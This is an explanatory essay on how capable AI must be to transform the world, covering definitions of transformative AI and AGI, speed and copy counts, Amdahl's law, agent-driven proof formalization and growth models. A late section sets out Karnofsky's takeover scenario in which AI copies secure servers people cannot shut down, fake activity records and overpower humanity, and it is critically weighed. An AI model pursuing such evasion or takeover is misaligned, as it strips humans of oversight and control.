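# How capable must an AI be to transform the world?

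## What makes an AI transformative

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. The term comes from the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, which was about to make the risks of AI a priority when Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted a term that identified systems by how much they could change the world and left open whether they have consciousness, emotions, or even most human abilities.

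Older terms describe the machine instead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ considerably. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. Researchers, companies and governments use all these terms to mark the point where AI becomes a much more serious concern, but they disagree about how capable a system must be to reach it. Capability here includes how fast the system thinks, how many copies of it can run, how many kinds of task it can do, how well it does each, and how much it can do to improve AI itself.

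Much of the disagreement comes from confusing an AI system's abilities with its effect on society. Testers can measure the abilities before anyone has put the system to use, but the effect also depends on the system's price, the law and what people decide to do with it. A fairly limited system that is cheap and widely used can therefore change society far more than a brilliant one that never leaves the laboratory.

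### How large an effect

Karnofsky's basic definition specifies only an effect, and economic growth is the natural way to measure it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, say that the industrial revolution sped up global growth roughly tenfold. Another tenfold increase would raise growth from today's 2 or 3 percent a year to 20 or 30 percent. They set the threshold for "explosive growth" at the top of that range, so world output in a year must exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes growth that is only a recovery from a crash. An economy growing at 30 percent a year doubles in under three years, compared with about 35 years at 2 percent.

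Smaller changes are also called industrial revolutions, however. According to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), the growth rate of world output per person roughly doubled with each of the later ones. It rose from 0.54 to 1.20 percent a year with the second, between about 1870 and 1914, and from 1.20 to 2.50 percent with the third, the digital revolution that began around 1970. In the paper's scenario of an AI-driven industrial revolution, GDP growth accordingly rises by a factor of about 2.3, which would turn 2 percent a year into a little under 5. So two forecasters can both predict "a new industrial revolution" from AI and differ more than fourfold in the growth they expect.

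Open Philanthropy explained in a later note that most people who came across its definition took it to mean something smaller than intended, often because they had heard talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much more modest. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. An effect can also become very hard to avoid decades before it appears in the statistics. The note suggests that by 1810 the eventual impact of industrialization may have been more or less guaranteed, although most of it had yet to happen.

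AI could also transform the world without the change ever appearing in growth statistics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that he expects growth of about 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone. Even if he is wrong, growth is a poor measure of some outcomes. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, gives the example of a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals and then becomes extremely stable. Output under such a state could grow at an ordinary rate, despite the change in who holds power and whether anyone can ever take it back.

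### Three levels of transformation

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) argues that all transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Transformative changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and extremity (how much they change them), which gives three levels of transformative change.

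Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical parallel is the nuclear weapon, which permanently altered how great powers deal with each other but had little effect on most of economic life. The middle level, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "transformative AI", is broad enough to affect most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Its main indicator is a pervasive rise in productivity. Electricity and the engine are both what economists call general purpose technologies, which start with much room for improvement, spread widely, have many uses and spill over into other fields. Radically transformative AI is just as broad, and its effects are extreme enough to change long-run trends in measures of human welfare, as only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done.

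Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the top level of this scheme, but within the scheme the same term means AI with an impact about as large as electricity's. To interpret a claim that transformative AI is near, a reader needs to know which meaning the writer intends.

The levels require different AI capabilities. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the AI of their own day could already be narrowly transformative if more widely used, through mass surveillance or swarms of autonomous weapons. For the middle level, they pointed to better language models and systems that learn to make decisions from recorded data. For the top level, they described systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks or automate substantial parts of science. They thought a collection of separate services could do this without a single human-like mind.

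The boundaries between levels are admittedly blurry. If surveillance made authoritarian rule unshakeable, a change in one domain would eventually affect all the others. At the top level, the great transitions seem to have come from clusters of technologies rather than single inventions. Steam power is the obvious candidate for the industrial revolution, but historians disagree about how much it explains. AI may be a partial exception, because it is less a single technology than a method for producing many.

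### Definitions that name an ability

Nobody can apply a definition based on AI's effects until those effects have occurred. Karnofsky therefore added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets any of three descriptions.

- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that later gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.
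- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages.
- It consists of surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI-centered technology that is itself the main driver of such a transition.

Only the description about jobs and wages is purely about what an AI can do. The other two also depend on the AI's effects, so one would have to wait for those effects to know whether an AI qualified. The fixed date also matters because people earn less from a kind of work as machines take it over, so a threshold of half of *current* wages would keep getting harder to reach. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the basic one, but noted that neither strictly implies the other.

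Half of all work became a common threshold for transformative AI. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least 50 percent of economically useful work. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "Economic Turing Test". As *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes it, an AI passes the test for a job if it does the work and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. Mann considers AI transformative once it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

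The weighting matters more than one might expect. Mann counts money, and Karnofsky counts jobs or wages. In a 2018 questionnaire, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked AI researchers about the percentage of distinct tasks that people are paid to do. A lawyer's job contains many such tasks, and AI might do half of them without replacing the lawyer. Half of all distinct tasks could account for much less or much more than half of all wages.

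Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, set the bar far higher. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy forecasting contest, whose rules described AGI as AI that can be trained, quickly and cheaply, to do almost every economically or strategically valuable task at about human cost or less. They took this to mean systems that already exist and operate at scale. They used a cost of $25 an hour, including computing, a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. Vehicles that automate every driving job do not meet this standard, nor do language models that read and write as well as people. Even an AI exactly as intelligent as a human, which advises governments and writes well-cited scientific papers, does not qualify if it takes outsized computing resources to run.

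Researchers in the 2018 survey expected a long gap between AI that could do half of human tasks and AI that could do nearly all of them. The survey drew 164 complete responses from attendees of three AI conferences. The median respondent gave even odds that AI systems could collectively do 50 percent of human tasks within 10 years, 90 percent within 25 years, and 99 percent within 50 years. These forecasts are old and are poor evidence about dates now, but they suggest that the people building the technology expected the step from 90 to 99 percent to take as long as reaching 90 percent. How growth responds as the share of tasks rises is a question for economic models of automation.

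### Single feats and work in bulk

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders insisted on cost and scale because they distinguished between two kinds of catastrophe. In one, an AI performs a single exceptional task that is beyond people, such as designing a nanorobot or a virus that wipes out humanity. The price of an hour's work is irrelevant because the task needs doing only once, and the AI needn't be versatile, since a system that could only design the virus would be dangerous enough. In the other kind, AI systems perform enormous numbers of tasks that are already possible, until machines have supplanted human labor. Whether that happens depends mostly on the systems' price and versatility.

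The distinction between feats and bulk work also applies to good outcomes. Designing a source of very cheap energy would be a feat, and automating the world's accounting would be bulk work. The distinction also affects what a test should measure, since the same model can look astonishing by one measure and mediocre by another. Someone worried about feats needs to know the best thing a system has ever done, even if it succeeded once in a thousand attempts and at great expense, as long as there is a way to tell the success from the failures. Someone interested in bulk work needs to know how well the system usually performs, how often it goes wrong and what it costs.

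Real cases often combine a single invention with a large amount of work. A new power plant design changes little until people build the plants, which takes a lot of labor, materials and permits. Karnofsky's automated scientists would do a large amount of research that might lead to just one invention.

### AGI and superintelligence

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score systems from 0 to 100 percent on the kinds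 of test batteries that psychologists give to people. *Pathways to AGI* cites leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, which defines it by its effect on a single company's accounts.

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives two reasons why "human level" is an imprecise standard. People differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of mental work. Intelligence also has many dimensions, so an AI that equals people on some of them will be far above them on others and far below them on the rest.

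*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) provides the most widely used framework for classifying AI systems by capability. It places systems on a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is whether it reaches that standard on one clearly scoped set of tasks or across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

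| Level | Performance | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
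| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structure) | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at a few of them. Rival definitions of AGI fall at different levels of the grid. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches most earlier uses of the term, and they expect that reaching that level might bring rapid social change. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Virtuoso.

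The grid is weakest on breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports the objection that it has only two settings, narrow and general, when breadth could be divided into five levels by the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. Morris and colleagues also decline to say what percentage of tasks counts as "most". A percentage is hard to choose because it matters which tasks are missing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20 percent. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since proposed replacing the single level with a profile that compares a system with a representative sample of adults on ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. They expect a system that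 falls below the human median on even one of the ten to struggle with some real-world work.

Definitions of superintelligence, the top of the scale, differ. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, requires an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. In the grid, a system qualifies if it beats the best human at a wide range of tasks by any margin. Keep the Future Human sets a higher bar than either, requiring a system to outperform the combined expertise of humanity. Bostrom also distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence thinks as a human does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds working together. A quality superintelligence thinks better at the same speed. The first two need no insights beyond those a person could reach with enough time or enough colleagues.

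People who agree on what GPT-6 Astra can do could still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 2026, and it operates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company thinks it likely marks the onset of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford hold that generality is what counts and that the language models of 2023 already had it, so Astra easily meets their standard. It fails Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's standard, because nearly all valuable work includes cooking, nursing and roofing, and a model that operates software does none of them. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the idea of AGI early, has a different complaint about present systems. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI”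 is imminent* that Bach thinks a truly intelligent machine would not need to read the whole internet first.

In a similar but more formal exercise, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones checked the claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. It held only under the family that measures task performance. Under definitions based on economic value, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was actually replacing labor. He did the scoring alone, and the systems have improved since, but the result fits the Astra case. Better evidence about capabilities will not settle the argument, because the definitions measure different things.

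### What a threshold claim has to state

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a stated effect becomes possible or likely. A claim that such a threshold exists is worth arguing about only if it specifies the ability in testable terms, the effect and its rough size, and how the two are related.

An ability is necessary for an effect if the effect cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the effect follows once the ability exists. Calling an ability a warning sign is a weaker claim than either, meaning only that it tends to appear before the effect, early enough for people to respond.

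Claims that some ability is enough to transform the world nearly always depend on unstated conditions. Karnofsky's criterion about wages includes the price of the work, which is part of why it is plausible. Most tests of ability leave such conditions out, and Morris and colleagues do so on purpose. They count a system as AGI if it *can* do the tasks, whether or not anyone deploys it, because deployment brings in legal and social obstacles unrelated to the machine. That is reasonable for a definition of AGI, but it means a system can reach a level on their grid without changing the world. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, for example, but noted that it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, similarly argue that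 generality alone does not enable a general purpose technology to drive broad social change. The technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and give rise to complementary inventions.

The claim that AGI is necessary for transformation is easier to test, because one counterexample would refute it. A narrower system that could transform the world would be a counterexample, and Karnofsky chose the term "transformative AI" to allow for that possibility.

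An ability treated as a warning sign may appear without much effect, or the effect may come without warning. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone raise the second possibility for their own levels of transformative AI, since a sudden advance could go straight to the top level. They say that when to expect such a jump is underexplored. Reaching a lower level also does not necessarily lead to a higher one, as nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not lead, at least directly, to anything broader.

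The proposal that AI will have become transformative once it solves famous open problems in mathematics names a clear ability, but leaves the effect vague and the relation between them unstated. If the ability is meant to be sufficient, the proposal needs an account of how proofs turn into medicines, machines or power. If it is meant to be necessary, the surveillance state is a counterexample, because AI could support one without solving such problems. The ability could still be a warning sign, but that would require evidence that whatever lets a system find such proofs also lets it do, or soon learn to do, the work that changes economies.

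## Speed and number of copies

An AI that thinks no better than a competent person could still think much faster, and its owner could run many copies of it. Taken far enough, these advantages lead to what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence. He estimates that a speed superintelligence running ten thousand times faster than a brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a group of minds that far outperforms any current organization across many general fields.

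An AI's owner can to some extent trade speed for copies, because the same chips can run a few copies quickly or many slowly. Which is better depends on the job. A thousand slow copies can sort a thousand unrelated files quickly, but a calculation of a thousand steps, each of which needs the previous answer, goes faster only if each step takes less time.

### The fast dog

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, distinguished faster thinking from better thinking. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) responded to the proposal that people could safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought the prisoners would surely find a way out, given years of their own time. (At that ratio, one week for the masters is about 19,000 years for the prisoners.) Vinge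 called this speed advantage "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than running a human-equivalent mind faster, though he found it hard to describe precisely.

To show that speed is not enough, Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and suggested that a thousand years of a dog's life would not add up to any human insight. Running a mind faster shortens the wait for whatever it would eventually work out, but doesn't help with problems it would never have solved.

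It is less clear how far this applies to a fast human mind. People write things down, teach each other and build on earlier results, so a thousand years of human effort does produce new knowledge. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Vinge, thought the important difference was between minds with general language and abstraction, which people have, and minds without them. If so, a lot of extra time could help a human-like mind much more than it would help the dog.

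Alexander Chislenko agreed with the point about the dog when Hanson invited comments on Vinge's ideas in 1998. If programmers can model only a small insect's intelligence, he wrote, a million times more memory and speed will give them "a lot of very fast insects". He argued that better minds would need better design methods, which slow humans or slow evolutionary programs would have to come up with (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*).

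The philosopher Max More accepted that once human-level AI existed, speeding it up would probably be easy. But such minds would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. He thought that a few of them would make little difference, and that millions working together would bring a "Surge" of impressively quick improvements but no sudden break with the past.

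Hanson objected that faster calculation makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but does not by itself make output grow faster from then on. Improvements also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Computer tools had made chip engineers far more capable over several decades, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up. This is a good argument against expecting too much from a single increase in speed, but it is weaker when the workforce keeps multiplying. In a later essay on the economics of the singularity, Hanson nevertheless expected an eventual break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

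### What a hundredfold speed-up is worth

More's objection can be put into numbers with a formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time. The rest goes on things like waiting for cells to grow or for an official to sign a form. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, the thinking part shrinks to *f*/*s* of the original total and the rest stays as it was. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

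S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The table applies this to a project that would normally take ten years.

| Share of time spent thinking (f) | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | The ten years become | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 4 years and 3 weeks | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 7 months | 20 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 40 days | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 37 days | no limit |

Pure mathematics is near the bottom of the table because it needs almost nothing except thought. A project in the top row gets nearly all the possible benefit of faster thinking from a hundredfold speed-up, since making the thinking instant would save only another three weeks out of four years.

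The formula's main weakness is that it treats *f* as fixed. Someone with almost unlimited time to think would plan the project differently. They might replace some experiments with simulations, choose the remaining ones more carefully, or run ten at once because they had already worked out what to do in each case. So the table underestimates how much projects can be sped up when their slow steps are avoidable.

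### A country of geniuses

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a computer for days or weeks. The computing resources that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

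Amodei repeats the definition two years later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he asks readers to imagine 50 million such people. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought the technology might be only one or two years away. His geniuses go beyond Vinge's weak superhumanity because each copy is also more skilled than the best humans.

Even so, Amodei rejects the idea that they would transform the world within days. He borrows the economic concept of marginal returns, the gain from adding a little more of one ingredient. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project can likewise reach a point where it gains little from more intelligence. He lists five things that could cause this.

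- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A cancer cure may therefore have a minimum development time, however clever the researchers are.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If they double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days.
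- **Human institutions.** Laws, clinical trial rules and people's habits all slow things down. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases.

He expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around many of these limits over time, though not the laws of physics. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now need live animals to learn, or design better clinical trials.

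His main example is biology, where he thinks that many more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries, such as new methods of gene editing, at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

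Amdahl's law limits how much faster thinking can speed up a single project. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the project finishes ten times sooner only if thinking took up about 91 percent of the original time, which is unusual in a laboratory. But Amodei's claim is about the number of discoveries a year, which can rise without any project finishing sooner if more projects run at once. For that, the geniuses would need many more laboratories or much better use of the existing ones. His evidence that talent is scarce is fairly convincing, but it doesn't show that laboratory space is plentiful.

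### Work that divides, and work that doesn't

Extra copies help only with work that can be divided among them. Amdahl's law covers this case too, and it is the one Amdahl had in mind when he wrote about computers with several processors. In this case, *f* is the share of the work that can be divided and *s* is the number of copies. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, a million copies will finish it less than ten times as fast as one.

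The part of a task that cannot be divided among copies is usually a chain of steps that depend on each other. Translators can split a long book by chapter, but adding chemists does not shorten a series of experiments if each result decides what the next experiment should be. Faster thinking would at least shorten the pauses between experiments.

FormaTheoria, a system built mainly at Tsinghua University, gives some idea of how much of the speedup from dividing work can be lost in practice. It formalizes proofs by translating them into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the network of results leading to one theorem contained 30,298 mathematical statements, with a longest chain of dependencies 458 levels deep. If every statement took equally long and there were always enough workers, dividing the work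 could make it about 66 times faster. FormaTheoria's parallel method was 4.2 times faster than working without parallelism. One reason is that it makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time, so that agents do not undo each other's work.

Programmers run into the same problem. Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 AI agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a machine can run. Anthropic says using several agents helps because a single session can do only one thing at a time and different agents can specialize. This worked well while there were many separate failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one giant task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Having 16 agents became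 useful again only when the researcher let an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, so that each agent could look for bugs in different ones.

### Eleven days and twenty-four days

Two formalization projects in 2026 show what a team of agents can do when the work is easy to divide. The first was on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected formalizing it to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents running its model Claude formalized the proof in 11 days in August 2026. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote none of the mathematics.

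In early attempts, adding agents was not enough, because they soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they also duplicated work. DAPLab, a Columbia University group, solved the problem with its Prove2Me platform, which keeps a shared graph of which theorems depend on which and stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent can therefore use a theorem that nobody has proved yet while another agent works on the proof.

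Once the statements in a proof are fixed, agents can prove them in any order, even though the steps depend on each other logically. This largely explains the speed. Few other kinds of work are like this. A biologist, for example, can't study cells until the experiment that produces them is done.

One false statement can waste all the work that relies on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it began, and caught several false ones early. They were much worse at predicting their own pace. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for a theorem of Barry Mazur's. That afternoon they cut the estimate to between a few days and a week, and they finished at about 9:40 that evening.

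The project also gives a rough idea of how fast current models write. The Fermat team produced about six billion tokens (pieces of text averaging perhaps three-quarters of a word) in 11 days, or roughly 6,300 a second. If the "dozens" of agents numbered between 24 and 96, each produced 65 to 260 tokens a second on average, or a 500-word page every 3 to 10 seconds. In his 2024 essay, Amodei said that a model could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20.

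Those figures make the agents seem more productive than they were. The agents generated about 460 tokens for each line of the finished proof, many times the length of a typical line of code. Most of the output was presumably reasoning, messages and failed attempts, so token rate alone is a poor measure of how quickly a model makes progress.

The other, much larger project was to formalize the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced that the company's engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of agents to write a complete Lean version, 43.1 million lines long, in 24 days. FormaTheoria had taken about seven months to formalize four theorems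 from the same proof.

Axiom's staff gave the agents a blueprint at the start. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows this blueprint, and Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) says the project consisted of 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Dividing up the work was not enough when a step in a published 1986 argument turned out to be false. To get past it, the AI system worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, to prove a new theorem.

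Both projects are close to the best case for speed and copies. The work was nearly all thinking, people had already found most of the argument, and a computer could check each piece as soon as an agent finished it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Few office or hospital jobs have an easy and perfect test of whether the work is right. The projects also used only dozens of agents, far fewer than millions.

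### How many copies could run

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky estimated how many copies a company could run after building the first human-level AI. Training a system takes far more computing than running it, so a company with enough computing power to train one could run a great many copies. He based his figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing such a system would need, partly by comparison with the brain. Training would take about 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second.

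10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computation used to train the AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of the computation used for training to the computation used for running, and this ratio is much lower for ordinary language models. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text, and running takes two for each token the model writes. The number of parameters cancels out, so the computation used for training could generate three times as many tokens as the training text contained. With 30 trillion tokens of training text, that would be 90 trillion tokens, enough for about 285,000 copies (roughly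 a thousandth of Karnofsky's population) to each write 10 tokens a second for a year.

This estimate is probably too low for current systems. Their training also includes a lot of trial and error, in which the model generates large amounts of text, and leading companies own more hardware than a single training run uses. However, agents use computing power for reading as well as writing, and 10 tokens a second from a present-day model may not equal one human worker. Amodei's "millions" of copies falls between the two figures. Even the lower figure is a lot of labor. Counting only what the agents write, 90 trillion tokens would cover 15,000 projects the size of the Fermat formalization.

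### Whether numbers would be enough

Karnofsky used his calculation to argue that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He asked readers to suppose that AI systems with human-like abilities were working together to overthrow humanity, and left the question of why they would do so for later.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have, until they number in the billions. Meanwhile they secure servers that people cannot shut down, perhaps by recruiting human allies to buy property or by faking the records of their activity on a company's machines. They then develop weapons, build robots and break into other people's computer systems until they can overpower everyone else. Karnofsky compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who attack using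 only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about such an attack, and so should also worry about AIs without bodies.

The starting population would not be enough by itself, since India has more than 300 million workers and could not defeat the rest of the world combined. Karnofsky's argument therefore also depends on the AIs' skill, their rapid growth and their ability to coordinate. He assumes that each copy can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer, which would require a very broad range of abilities. Growth would also require chips, power stations and factories, which take time to build however fast the AIs think.

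Coordination might be easier for AIs than for people. For example, an army of AI copies that share the same values would have fewer deserters than a human army. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, imagines in an interview with Rodriguez that one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. He says that about ten minds would then decide almost everything, because all the copies of one system share the same values.

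But copies tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* advisers have a correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a million copies do about as well as two independent advisers. Shared mistakes matter little in formalization, where Lean catches them, but they would matter a lot in a secret plot that has to work the first time.

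Karnofsky also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single system could take over. He replies that this balance of power would not help if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to cooperate against us. That is true, but their willingness to cooperate is a large assumption. Copies of one model might cooperate readily, but a rival company's model might side with its owners. If half the world's AIs defended humanity, the attackers would lose much of their advantage in numbers.

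People might also notice the plot and switch the machines off. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly. Hiding a large population would still be difficult. At 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 300 million copies would need about 30 million Nvidia H100-class chips, even if every chip ran at full capacity. The chips alone would use about 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Better chips would reduce these numbers, but today an underground headquarters could hold only a small fraction of that population. The AIs could more plausibly hide in ordinary data centers, where Karnofsky expects most of them to be anyway, doing useful work for customers who pay for the electricity.

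## Breadth: how much work AI must be able to do

Running an AI faster or in more copies does not help with a task it cannot do. If software handles every part of selling houses except showing people around, sales still depend on how many viewings the staff can fit into a week. In economic models built around such bottlenecks, the last tasks that need people can matter more than all the tasks AI takes over first.

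Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, notes that people now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s on their desks, but are not 100 million times more productive. US growth stayed at about 2 percent a year throughout (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Jones explains this with "weak links". In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although nearly everything else on board worked. Ordinary work has weak links too. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that do matrix calculations very quickly, while people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test.

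### The share left to people

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, builds weak links into a model of the whole economy. In the model, output comes from many tasks. People do each task until a machine can do it, and then machines take over. The automated share is the fraction of tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI can do without people.

The results depend heavily on how easily tasks can substitute for each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution (σ). If σ is 0, production follows a fixed recipe, and free flour is useless to a baker who has run out of eggs. If σ is between 0 and 1, the baker can adjust the recipe somewhat but still needs eggs. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task would make total output unlimited. Arithmetic has become almost free without making total output unlimited, which is a good reason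 to think σ is below 1.

Suppose AI makes a share *f* of all tasks free, in any quantity, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task then has 1/(1 − *f*) times as many workers as before. The free tasks also make each worker's effort go further, by an amount that depends on σ. Together, these two effects multiply output by

(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Automated share (f) | Output at σ = 0 | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
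|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law with infinitely fast thinking. Each time the share of work left to people halves, output doubles at σ = 0 and quadruples at σ = 0.5, so going from 98 to 99 percent automation has the same proportional effect as going from 0 to 50 percent. We therefore learn little from the claim that AI can do 90 percent of the work, because automating the next few percent could have a larger effect than all the automation before it.

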